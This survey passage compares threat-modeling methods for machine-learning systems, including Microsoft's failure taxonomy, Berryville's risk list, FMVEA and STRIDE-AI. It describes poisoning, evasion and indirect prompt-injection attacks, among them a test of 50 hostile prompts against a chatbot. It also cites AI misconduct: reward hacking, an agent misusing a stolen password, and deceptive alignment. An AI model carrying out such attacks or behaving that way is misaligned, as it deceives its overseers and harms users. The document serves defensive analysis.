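Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means only they can modify the system, and availability means they can access it. The integrity label doesn't fit evasion exactly, because evasion leaves the model unchanged. Siva Kumar and colleagues also record how much the attacker has to know. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends queries and sees the answers, while in a white-box attack they know the algorithm or have the model's code.

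The other half covers unintentional failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend |
| Side effects | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase while moving a box |
| Distribution shift | A simulated agent that has learned to avoid lava fails once the lava has moved slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | A search through unaltered inputs turns up some that the model gets wrong |
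| Common corruption | Fog, noise or a change in brightness lowers accuracy |
| Incomplete testing | Engineers test against altered stop signs but overlook one that the wind has knocked down |

The only extra field for these six failures records what each one compromises, and the entry is always "safety of the system". A team could not use this field to sort the accidents, and would have to work out causes, effects and controls itself before adding the accidents to an FMEA. Siva Kumar and colleagues also define an unintentional failure narrowly, as a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome. That definition fits the robot, which did move the box, but not a classifier that misreads a sign in fog, because the classifier's output is incorrect.

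Seven of the 11 attacks break no traditional rule about access. The attacker sends queries as a customer would, or contributes data as other users do. The people who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, only needed to be Twitter users. A log of failed logins will not reveal an attack that requires no privileges. The four "yes" entries are less certain than they look, because whether a provider has misused its access to a customer's model may depend on the contract between them.

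Adam Shostack disputed the list's first "no", for the X-ray, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). In his sketch of how a clinic might handle such images, someone who alters an X-ray has to put it back in the clinic's image store, which requires special privileges. Altering the file is also tampering, a traditional form of misuse. Shostack complained that the list comes without a system diagram showing where the attacker is.

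The objection limits what we can conclude from the count of seven. Answering "No" to the access question is right for someone who submits their own picture to an online service, but not for an outsider attacking the clinic in Shostack's sketch. On the camera team's diagram, placing stickers requires no privileges because anyone can reach the sign. For altered photographs, the answer depends on whether the manufacturer accepts whatever its customers' cars upload. The team should therefore answer the access question again for each flow in its diagram.

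Shostack nevertheless saw a use for ML-specific lists. He would not expect analysts working through STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks without special training.

### What happens to the accidents

The guide's 11 numbered threats match the 11 attacks one for one and include none of the six accidents. Marshall and colleagues did not derive threats from the accidents either, although a failure mode can be a starting point for finding threats, as in the later method STRIDE-AI.

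Some of the questions for security reviews still concern accidents. Besides asking about wrong outputs that trigger no error report, Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team could explain a sudden drop in the model's confidence, and whether it can track true and false positives across several models. These questions might well expose a distribution shift, as might the one about skew in the training data, although that one is presented as a way to detect poisoning. No question covers a badly chosen reward or unrealistic tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, comes up once, in a question about training on uncurated public content.

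Shostack was surprised to find very little about bias in the questions, the attacks or the accidental failures. Three of the eight questions on harm to customers concern trolls or bad publicity, which he thought reflected the experience with Tay. Bias could count as a distribution shift when, for example, a face recognition system is used on groups who were rare in its training data. But he pointed out that bias can also come from data that represents the world accurately. A résumé filter trained on an accurate record of unfair hiring would reproduce the unfairness, and a team checking for distribution shift would find none. He acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere in its process.

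He also worried that so many review questions implied a security adviser who arrives at the end of a project, when the design is hard to change. His remedy was to put the questions in the future tense. "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" becomes "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?", which a team can discuss before it collects any data. He added a question about what the team will do each time it adds a data source.

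In the bug bar, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) leave the accidents out altogether. They acknowledge that the list covers both kinds of failure, but restrict the bug bar to malicious behavior that would lead to a security incident or a fix. This is how some of the entries fare across the three documents:

| Entry in the list | Threat modeling guide | Bug bar |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Critical if targeted, important if indiscriminate | Included |
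| Model stealing | Important for security-sensitive models, moderate for others | Included |
| Membership inference | Included as a privacy issue, without a security rating | Included |
| Flaw in supporting software | Up to critical, depending on the flaw | Left out |
| Distribution shift | Indirect review questions only | Left out |
| Reward hacking | No numbered threat or direct question | Left out |

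It is reasonable to leave accidents out of a bug bar, since security responders have little to do when fog confuses a camera. But the recommended route doesn't lead engineers to any other guidance on accidents. An engineer who looks up "common corruption" finds only a definition and an example, without the questions, defenses and severity rating given for "poisoning".

The current online version of the bug bar no longer has severity ratings and refers readers to a separate classification, which Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) explains. Under that classification, an incorrect output alone is not a vulnerability. Evasion qualifies only if someone alters valid inputs in a clear way, the alteration consistently produces incorrect outputs, and the effect on security can be demonstrated. Mud accidentally splashed on a sign does not qualify,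 nor does a single photograph that happens to fool the model. Severity depends on who is harmed, and a case is usually out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated answer.

Microsoft's resulting table makes finer distinctions than the 2019 guide. It rates the severity of model theft as critical if the weights are confidential and low if they are public. Poisoning is critical if the model makes decisions about other users and low if it affects only the attacker. The table also separates inferring whether a record was in the training data from inferring something about the person it describes. These were conflated in the 2019 hospital example.

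A sticker on a road sign is harder to classify. The 2019 guide lists shining colored light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car runs it as a critical threat. In the later table, altering an input is critical or important if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf. If it only influences the output, it is a content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses under its principles for responsible AI. Physical danger does not appear in any row. To get a critical or important rating for a sticker that makes a car accelerate, the camera team would have to argue that accelerating is a privileged action on the driver's behalf. Microsoft wrote the table for its own products and reserves the right to rate anything it omits, so the gap matters mainly to teams that use the table for other purposes.

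### Seventy-eight risks around one diagram

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning started *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) from a diagram of a generic ML system with nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm and outputs. They went through the components and found 78 risks. A team matches its system to the nine components, as McGraw and colleagues did for Google's translation system, and then considers the risks of each. For the camera, raw data would be the streets, and outputs would be the limits it sends to the speed assistant.

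McGraw and colleagues cover attacks and accidents in the same entries. Under the trustworthiness of raw data, they ask how an attacker might tamper with the data and what happens if it drifts or disappears. Another entry covers face recognition systems that become racist because of badly designed datasets, the kind of problem that Shostack missed in Microsoft's documents. An entry on metadata describes a classifier trained on high-resolution stock photos of dogs and cat pictures from Facebook. The model may learn to tell them apart by details of the image file, and someone who can edit those details can then make it misclassify images.

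The ten risks that McGraw and colleagues consider most important include both actions by attackers and flaws that engineers introduce unintentionally. One such flaw is overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data and so does badly on new inputs. An overfitted model is also particularly easy to attack. In their view, no system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure. A team can learn about both problems from a single entry on overfitting, whereas a list that separated attacks from accidents would need a cross-reference.

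Putting attacks and accidents side by side makes a list less orderly. In a second post, *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack had trouble telling the risk to data confidentiality from the risk to data storage, since he expected the first to include the second. He also found the entries dissimilar, since some are things an attacker could do, some are things that could go wrong, and some are effects, such as legal trouble over copyrighted data. A team would have to sort the entries before using them in an FMEA.

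Shostack thought the list was more like a library than a prompt. Analysts can keep the six words of STRIDE in their heads during a meeting, but not 78 risks. Software can make such a library easier to use. According to Dark Reading's *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning*, IriusRisk based the ML library in its threat modeling tool on the Berryville framework. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning also adapted the 78 risks to large language models in January 2024, according to its *BIML Results*.

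### Lists for agents

Unlike an image classifier, an agent can misuse a password or delete files, and newer lists reflect this. Microsoft published taxonomies for agents in 2025 and 2026. Three lists by other researchers relate failures to threats in different ways: by who or what caused the failure, by an underlying weakness, or by what the failure harms.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from GovTech Singapore and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, organize their risk register by cause. Every entry needs an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard. The elements are the agent's components, such as its memory, the design of the system around it, and its capabilities, such as running code. There are only three failure modes:

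- Agent failure: the agent performs badly, is unreliable or pursues the wrong aims.
- External manipulation: a malicious person causes the agent to deviate from what it should do.
- Tool or resource malfunction: something the agent uses fails, is inadequate or has come under an attacker's control.

In one example from Khoo and colleagues, an agent overwhelms a database with inefficient queries. They list the element as the agent's ability to manage files and data, the failure mode as agent failure, and the hazard as disruption of the application and infrastructure. They count this as a security risk even though nobody attacked the system. In a second example, a malicious website enables prompt injection through the agent's internet access. In a third, a badly written tool carries out a privileged action without first checking the user's permissions.

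The register has separate fields for cause and hazard, so it can include the agent that used a stolen password to copy test answers from a supplier. The team can record the failure mode as agent failure and list hazards concerning data and access without first deciding whether the event was an accident or an attack. But the third failure mode covers both tools that an attacker has taken over and tools that are merely broken, so the team would have to separate them again to estimate how likely each is.

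Teams can also use the format to generate candidate risks. Khoo and colleagues list 20 elements (4 components, 3 aspects of design and 13 capabilities) and pair each with 3 failure modes, which gives 60 combinations. Some make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. They suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short, but a team that followed the rule strictly would discard a risk just because it was new.

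*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the mechanisms underlying both failures and attacks. It sorts threats into 17 families, of which 7 come from flaws within the agent, 4 from outside attackers, and 6 from the agent's interaction with tools, people or other agents. It assigns each family one of six main mechanisms, along with up to two that make the threat worse. The counts below come from the paper's table of assignments.

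| Mechanism | Inner flaws | Outside attacks | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses content it reads with instructions | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stored information persists without checks on its origin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tools turn a small error into a powerful action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent trusts observations it has not verified | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors build up over many steps | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents affect one another and responsibility becomes unclear | 0 | 0 | 4 |

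Only two of the six mechanisms are the main explanation for both an internal flaw and an external attack. Unverified observations are the clearer example. An agent that misreads a web page on its own and one that reads a falsified page both act on information they should have checked, so the same check could help with either.

Attacks and inner flaws are less closely linked through stored information. An attacker plants a record in the agent's memory, and the agent later trusts it. Among inner flaws, Xu and colleagues mainly describe forgetting. For example, an agent playing the game Werewolf lost earlier parts of the conversation and treated a dead player as alive. Checking where a record came from would stop the planted one but would not restore the lost conversation. A shared mechanism is therefore a reason to look for a shared remedy, but a team still needs to test that remedy on both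 problems.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) organizes failures by whether they harm safety, alignment with what people want, transparency, privacy or governance. Its table has 12 types of failure. In one, a loop makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. In another, an agent told to remove old files deletes active ones with "old" in their names. Only one of the 12 examples mentions an attacker, whose code the agent runs. The text discusses prompt injection at length, but the table has no row for it because the rows describe results and prompt injection is a way to cause them.

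Syed and colleagues rate five of the 12 types critical and the other seven high. They call the ratings "author-assigned illustrative assessments" and say that nobody has validated them empirically. The ratings combine how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice in time. They don't include likelihood, so they cannot replace an RPN. Syed and colleagues also assume a typical high-stakes setting, which helps explain why they rate nothing below high. A team building a lower-stakes system, such as a scheduling assistant, would have to rate all 12 types again.

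### Using a list

The lists are most useful for checking coverage. A camera team that had only done an FMEA would find model stealing on Microsoft's list and could add it to its analysis. Comparing the lists also reveals omissions in them. Bias, for example, is easy to find in the Berryville document but hard to find in Microsoft's. Agreement between lists is weaker evidence that they are complete, because the lists draw on much of the same research.

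A list can also give people a common vocabulary. Siva Kumar and colleagues tested an early version of theirs with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organizations and governments. Developers and lawyers often interpreted ML failures as familiar attacks such as data theft, so the next version explained the differences. But different lists use "failure mode" to mean different things. Khoo and colleagues use it for a broad type of cause, Xu and colleagues for a weakness in the agent's architecture, and Syed and colleagues usually for a harmful result. A team that copies from all three should translate the entries into its own columns first.

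The number of attacks or accidents on a list does not indicate how often they happen. Microsoft's list has almost twice as many attacks as accidents, but it grew out of a wave of papers about attacks. For the entry on incomplete testing, Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who consider a stop sign knocked down by wind more realistic than an attack on the model. McGraw and colleagues put adversarial examples at the top of their ten main risks while conceding that these may get disproportionate attention.

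Tests of attacks provide only part of the missing information. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 indirect prompt injections, in which attacks on an agent based on GPT-4, a 2023 model, succeeded about a quarter of the time. The benchmark does not measure how often anyone attempts such attacks, and lists of threats don't record this either.

A company can adopt a list without showing that it helps teams find more problems. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its security development process for the whole organization, which shows that the company adopted their list. They also say that its data scientists and security engineers now share the list's terms and can threat model their systems more effectively, but they don't compare them with teams that worked without the list. Khoo and colleagues argue that threat modeling frameworks for agents are too complex for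 developers without security training, which is plausible but would need a trial with such developers.

Shostack suggested measuring usability. McGraw and colleagues wrote their document for ML engineers, security practitioners and ML security specialists, but Shostack suspected it would work best for the specialists. To test this, researchers could give all three groups the same system to analyze, let half of each group use the document, and compare the problems found with and without it.

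## Methods that derive threats from failure modes

Besides consulting published lists of known problems, a team can look for threats in its own FMEA table by asking whether someone could cause each failure mode on purpose. The camera team's row on dirty signs would lead it to consider attackers who put stickers on signs, and a row on mislabeled photographs would lead it to consider data poisoning. Researchers have built methods on this idea, first for industrial equipment and later for ML.

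### Attackers in the FMEA table

Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues (2014), in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, proposed failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis, or FMVEA. For each part of the system, analysts list failure modes and also "threat modes", the ways in which its security can fail, which they take from STRIDE. Most elements of an FMEA row have a counterpart for attacks:

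| FMEA | FMVEA | Camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Vulnerability | The classifier misreads a sign with certain stickers |
| Random event | Threat agent | Someone who puts up the stickers |
| Failure mode | Threat mode | Tampering with the image of the sign |
| Failure effect | Threat effect | The camera reports 80 where the sign shows 30 |
| Frequency | Attack probability | A score from 4 to 12 |

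Other columns record what the system was doing at the time, the effect on the whole system, and the severity of that effect. There is no column for detection.

The attack probability is a sum of four ratings, two for the attacker and two for the system:

attack probability = motivation + capabilities + reachability + unusualness

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Target of opportunity | Mildly interested | Main target |
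| Capabilities | Low | Medium | High |
| Reachability | No network | Private network | Public network |
| Unusualness | Restricted technology | Commercially available | Standard |

The last name is misleading, because the most ordinary technology gets the highest rating. The reasoning is that attackers know more about common systems.

Schmittner and colleagues tried the method on an engine test stand, an industrial rig that runs engines and measures their performance. Its measuring devices connect internally to a control panel and over a mobile-phone connection to a maintenance system. The rows they print cover an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. They score each row for a determined insider with little technical skill (3 + 1) and for a hacker with more skill who is only looking for an easy target (1 + 2).

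| What the attacker does | Connection | Severity | Insider | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends false measurements | Internal | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| Sends false data on the device's condition | Mobile | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts login details | Mobile | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
| Intercepts configuration changes | Internal | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

The failure in the last row is catastrophic because the stand tilts engines to test their lubrication in curves. If one device runs the wrong measuring cycle during the tilt, it could destroy the engine and the stand.

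Because the ratings are added, points for skill can make up for a lack of access. An attacker needs physical access to use the internal connection, so a hacker who never enters the plant cannot use it. The hacker still scores 7, only one point below an insider who works next to the machine.

The reachability scale also doesn't suit ML systems that take input from the physical world. A sticker attack on the camera uses no network, so its reachability would be rated 1, although anyone with a ladder can put the sticker up. If the hacker has ratings of 1 and 2 and the technology is rated 2 for unusualness, the sticker would score 6, while an attack on the car's public update channel would score 8. The camera team would have to redefine reachability to include physical access from the street.

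The survey *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes a final step in which the team multiplies severity by probability to get a "risk number". If the four severity levels were numbered 1 to 4, the insider who intercepts configuration changes would score 32 and the insider who intercepts login details only 9. But Schmittner and colleagues point out that stolen login details may be the first step of a further attack. They acknowledge that FMVEA, like FMEA, deals only with single causes and can therefore overlook multi-stage attacks. They suggest adding fault trees and attack trees.

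An FMVEA table can list both accidents and attacks and rate them on the same severity scale, but the team cannot rank them together because nobody has worked out how an attack score of 8 compares with a part failure rate of 0.3%. Schmittner and colleagues looked for data that might help and found an experiment in which the security company Trend Micro set up three decoy industrial systems and recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, but advise against using such figures in a quantitative analysis.

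STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed, applies STPA to security and so does without a table of failing parts.

### From an asset's function to a threat

STRIDE-AI applies a similar idea to ML. Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, introduced it as a way for security practitioners to find threats to ML systems, and added explicit FMEA steps in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). They begin with assets, which here means anything that a stage of the life cycle uses or produces. They describe 18 in detail, including raw data, labels, a trained model and its predictions. For the camera team's labeled photographs, the method would go like this:

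1. List the asset's functions. The photographs teach the classifier which limit each sign shows. The team also asks what the asset must not do, such as reveal where a customer drives.
2. List what each function depends on, including functions of other assets. Correct labels depend on the people who check them, and varied photographs depend on the cars that upload them.
3. List the defects that could impair each function, with causes or effects. Labeled data fails if enough items are missing, enough false items get in, or enough labels are wrong.
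4. Decide which security property each failure violates. Wrong labels violate integrity.
5. Look up the matching STRIDE threat. For integrity, it is tampering.
6. Draw a threat tree, which is an attack tree with the threat as its root, to find the conditions under which the threat could come true.
7. Rank the threats.

The people responsible for each type of asset do the first step, "action managers" do the next two, and security analysts take over from there. For the fourth and fifth steps, Mauri and Damiani pair six properties with the six STRIDE threats and define each property for ML:

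| Property | Meaning for an ML system | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The output verifiably came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorized parties cannot change or add to the information in the life cycle | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model generated its output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output | Information disclosure |
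| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorized parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs | Elevation of privilege |

An ordinary FMEA has no row for model theft, but asking what an asset must not do adds one. Mauri and Damiani answer, among other things, that a model's parameters should not reveal its training data and that its architecture must not give away details of the training algorithm. This makes secrecy part of an asset's function, so a leak counts as a failure.

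They define confidentiality more exactly for training data. Let f be the training set and F the model trained on it. Now replace one entry e with a random entry r and train a second model, F′, on the result:

f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if including e reveals nothing about e, so that someone who observes F can learn the same about e as someone who observes F′. A nearest-neighbor model is an extreme failure. It returns F(x) = f(pₓ), where pₓ is the training example closest to the input x, so it contains the whole training set, and anyone who receives the model also receives the data. The definition is very strict if taken literally, because most useful models depend at least slightly on each example. Differential privacy, the mathematical theory that the 2021 paper cites here, allows a small, bounded difference between the two models.

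For the ranking, Mauri and Damiani use DREAD, a scoring scheme that was designed to go with STRIDE. They chose it partly because they find Microsoft's bug bar hard to explain to people without security expertise. An analyst rates each threat from 1 to 10 on five questions and takes the average:

- Damage potential: how much harm would the attack do?
- Reproducibility: how reliably can an attacker repeat it?
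- Exploitability: how easy is it to carry out?
- Affected users: how many people would it harm?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker find the weakness?

The team can also score the severity of each failure mode from its effects, separately from DREAD. To keep the two scores consistent, Mauri and Damiani suggest passing the failure mode's severity on to the threats associated with it, for example as a lower bound:

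threat severity = max(failure mode severity, DREAD estimate)

A threat should be rated at least as severe as the accidental failure it is derived from, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous street on which to cause it. For example, if a team assigns a severity of 9 when mud makes a car read a speed limit of 30 as 80, it should assign at least a 9 when an attacker's sticker causes the same error.

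### A solar farm's training data

Mauri and Damiani illustrate STRIDE-AI with a system that predicts hardware failures at solar power stations. Light-source, a European renewable energy company, owns the data, and the model runs on TOREADOR, a platform from an EU research project. Sensors at a power station send readings to a data logger, a small networked card that signs the readings and forwards them to Light-source. The company labels the readings it wants to use for training and streams them to TOREADOR, which trains the model. The trained model sends its predictions back to Light-source, whose staff can replace a component before it fails.

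The training data stream is labeled data, for which Mauri and Damiani require integrity and authenticity. The matching threats are tampering and spoofing. Spoofing could go in either direction, since an attacker might pose as Light-source to feed data to the model, or pose as the model to receive data from Light-source. The tampering tree, slightly simplified, has two branches:

- Goal: corrupt the training data stream. Either of these is enough:
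  - Inject records that did not come from Light-source, with random or chosen labels
  - Flip the labels on records that did come from Light-source

The analyst can delete the first branch because an attacker without the secret key cannot sign an invented reading, as with Alice's message authentication code. The second branch stays because the logger signs a reading before it has a label. If someone changes a label from "healthy" to "about to fail" on Light-source's platform, the reading is still genuine and its signature is still valid.

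The most useful result of the case is that the tree shows exactly what the signature covers. An analyst who only wrote "tampering: data is signed" in a threat table might have looked no further. The tree also suggests a remedy, which is for Light-source to sign each reading again together with its label. That would protect the labels on their way to TOREADOR, but not from someone who can change them before the second signature. Neither branch covers an attacker who interferes with a sensor, because the logger would sign the false readings as usual.

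Mauri and Damiani also examined the trained model and then scored three threats:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of the training data stream | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering with the training data stream | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering with the trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

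All three count as medium risks. In the example for the last row, someone with remote access to the platform moves the model from a GPU to a slower CPU. This doubles the delay, so the model's predictions are out of date when they arrive. Many analysts would call this denial of service, but Mauri and Damiani call it tampering. They also identify denial of service as a threat to the trained model but do not score it.

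The order of the first two threats depends on one judgment. If a second analyst gave tampering a 5 for damage, the same as spoofing, both threats would average 4.0.

The lower-bound rule is not used in the case because Mauri and Damiani give no severities for the failure modes. Suppose that a badly trained model could lead to a long power cut, with a severity of 8, and that all three threats could cause it. Applying the rule to the DREAD averages would raise every threat to 8 and erase the ranking. A DREAD average combines how bad an attack would be with how easy it is, while a failure mode's severity covers only how bad the failure would be. A team that adopts the rule should therefore apply it only to the damage rating. This would give averages of 4.6, 4.6 and 5.6, so the threat to the model would still rank first.

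The rule can also set the minimum too high. The failure mode "enough labels are wrong" may be severe, but an attacker who can flip only a few labels might not cause it. The team would have to check that the attacker can cause the whole failure before copying its severity.

### How closely the threats follow from the failures

STRIDE-AI is meant to lead from a failure mode to a property and then to a threat, but its published tables give each asset a set of properties without showing which failure mode violates which property. Some entries are also hard to derive from the failures listed. For model parameters, Mauri and Damiani list two failures: the model performs poorly, or someone uses the parameters to hide information in its output. They assign confidentiality to the parameters and give model theft as the known attack. Theft is a real threat, but neither listed failure leads to it. It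 follows from the answer about what parameters must not reveal.

Other entries in the table don't match their own examples. For labeled data, Mauri and Damiani describe an attack on availability, in which someone adds so many random samples that no model can learn anything useful, but availability is missing from that row. For raw data, they describe an attacker who stealthily modifies the data, but integrity is missing. The 2021 paper does assign integrity to the raw data in the solar case. The analysts evidently used their own judgment there, which was sensible, but another team working from the general table could miss the threat.

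The definition of availability causes a larger problem. Since a model is "available" only if its outputs are useful, almost anything that makes a model worse violates availability and counts as denial of service. Denial of service appears for 13 of the 18 assets, more than any other threat. One of these assets is the requirements, which describe what the model is supposed to do. Unclear requirements can produce a bad model, but Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements. Their evidence for including this threat is a set of legal cases about defective requirements.

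STRIDE-AI thus turns accidental failure modes into threats. If the camera team has too few photographs of dirty signs, its raw data does not represent the streets well, and STRIDE-AI lists denial of service among the threats. A security analyst might respond by controlling who can upload photographs, which would not supply the missing ones. Someone could also cause the gap deliberately. Mauri and Damiani mention reports of companies that released biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it. Collecting more photographs would help with an accidental gap, while checking the supplier would help with a deliberate one. FMVEA can cover both kinds of cause, whereas STRIDE-AI mainly produces a list of threats.

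Mauri and Damiani also leave out much of what makes FMEA useful for setting priorities. They set aside the consequences of failure modes to concentrate on finding them, and they do not score how often a failure happens or how hard it is to notice. They acknowledge that severity, frequency and detectability would allow a more comprehensive ranking. They use DREAD instead, but describe its ratings as subjective and sometimes inconsistent, and note that experts no longer recommend relying on it alone. They consider it good enough for a quick first assessment, which fairly describes the solar case.

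It is hard to tell how much the FMEA steps contribute. In 2021, Mauri and Damiani had a table of failure modes but not the function lists, prerequisites or facilitation questions that they added later, yet they identified the same two threats to the training data, drew the same trees and gave the same ratings of 4.0 and 4.4. The added steps made no visible difference to that part of the case. This is weak evidence against them, since Mauri and Damiani reused their earlier analysis. But neither paper compares the method with ordinary STRIDE, and an analyst who applied STRIDE to the flow between Light-source and TOREADOR would also have identified tampering. The distinction between signed readings and unsigned labels came from drawing the tree and knowing how the loggers work.

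The questions are most worth borrowing, since they take little time and help engineers find threats without knowing the attack literature. "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" covers accidents, and "How could the asset be abused or misused?" covers attacks. A team could ask both in its FMEA meeting and still run STRIDE separately, which might catch threats the meeting missed because they match no failure mode.

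### Later work on language models and agents

Several later papers mention STRIDE-AI. *Graph of Effort* (2025) describes it as an extension of STRIDE for finding weaknesses in deployed AI systems, and *AegisShield* (2025) includes it among case studies of STRIDE in different fields. These mentions show that researchers know the method, but they are not tests of it. Mauri and Damiani put their tables and case material in an online repository, which contains no software release.

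In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed eight papers on threat modeling for AI, including both papers by Mauri and Damiani. They found that evaluations of such methods remained limited, especially in industry. They then tried three methods on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of language models. They did not try STRIDE-AI because they gave priority to methods for generative AI and classed STRIDE-AI as a method for traditional ML.

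One of the three methods, a framework for AI services, resembles STRIDE-AI in listing STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the threats from each method with ten categories of risk for language models from OWASP, a community of security practitioners. Nine of the categories applied to the company's system, and the framework covered three of them: disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning, and excessive use of resources. It missed prompt injection, which the other two methods found. A threat list based on older ML attacks can therefore overlook one of the most important attacks on a language model. STRIDE-AI's tables could have the same gap, because Mauri and Damiani compiled them before language models were in wide use.

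None of the three methods covered the remaining five categories. Two of these, misinformation and excessive agency, can cause harm without an attacker. Misinformation occurs when a model states something false and people rely on it, and excessive agency occurs when an agent has more power than its task requires. An FMEA of the company's report generator would probably include "report contains a false figure" as a failure mode. Starting from failures might have helped with the categories these methods missed, but nobody tested this. The trial also involved only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which category.

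*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a second method with the same name. It also adapts STRIDE to AI, but it has no FMEA steps, and the paper doesn't cite Mauri and Damiani. The method replaces each STRIDE category with an AI version. For example, elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. To score risk, the method multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5.

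They tested the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. Using the threat model, they identified indirect prompt injection as a likely problem. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the researchers stripped formatting from retrieved documents and marked off the emails from the chatbot's instructions. They must have rounded some of the figures, because they report an 85% success rate for one group of 30 runs, which would be 25.5 successes. The test shows that the two defenses worked against these prompts, but not that the threat model found more than a simple checklist would have. It also provides no evidence about the earlier STRIDE-AI.

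DREAD has also carried over to language models. According to *Graph of Effort*, one analyst combined it with STRIDE for this purpose, and *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a proposal for threat modeling of applications that contain language models, likewise notes earlier work that used the pair. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat model of an agent that monitors a computer network, uses a product closer to the RPN:

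risk = probability × impact × exploitability

Each rating runs from 1 to 3. *Securing Agentic AI* gives moderate priority to a threat rated 2 on every scale, which scores 8, and high priority to one that is likely and harmful but hard to exploit, which scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. A one-point difference is a weak reason to prioritize them differently. It is also unclear how an attack that is hard to carry out can be very likely, unless many people are trying it. The score uses exploitability where the RPN uses detection, so a threat gets no extra points if nobody would notice it.

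FMEA itself has reached language models too. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes it among strategies for managing risk in systems built on them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example row for a model's alignment mechanism, the training meant to make it behave as people want:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback | Deceptive alignment | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers | The system takes harmful actions that nobody asked for |

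Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims during training while it pursues others. The row would be hard for STRIDE-AI to handle because the failure can be catastrophic without violating any of the six properties. The outputs look useful, so availability in Mauri and Damiani's sense is intact, and integrity is intact because no unauthorized person has changed anything. An analyst could still derive a threat from the cause by asking who might want reviewers to reward the wrong outputs. Someone who bribed reviewers or altered their ratings would be tampering with the training data. The team could protect the ratings from such an attacker, as Light-source might protect its labels, but the original failure would remain.

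The step from failure to threat is easier for agents that read outside content. Xu and colleagues work back from threats to weaknesses, but a team can go in the other direction by asking whether someone could use a hidden instruction to cause an action the agent might take by mistake. An agent that might delete the wrong files by accident might also delete them because of a sentence in an email. Each harmful action in the agent's FMEA is thus a candidate goal for an attack tree, with indirect prompt injection as one branch. The team would then check which outside content the agent reads before it can take that action.

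## Case studies on AI systems

The solar-farm analysis covered one small system and scored three threats. Three later projects studied larger subjects. One group applied FMEA and STPA to an image generator, another created an FMEA template for the whole model development process, and a third built attack trees for an agent with access to a company's email and database.

### Six analyses of an image generator

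In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) examined whether unmodified FMEA and STPA would identify social and ethical harms, such as demeaning stereotypes, in professional artists' use of text-to-image products. They worked without detailed information about a particular model. To learn how such products are made, they held workshops with 15 artists from six countries, interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released image models, and read published material on how developers filter training data.

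They then did one FMEA and one STPA at each of three scopes:

| Scope | What it includes | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Six filtering steps that turn source data into a training set | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | A prompt filter, the image model and a filter for finished images | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker who makes storyboards for a client | 11 | 9 |

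Each method produced 47 items, but the equal totals mean little because they depend on where the analysts chose to stop. The FMEA covered only three of seven steps for the filmmaker, and the STPA covered four of six control actions for data processing. Readers also can't check all the items, because the appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions for data processing and for integration.

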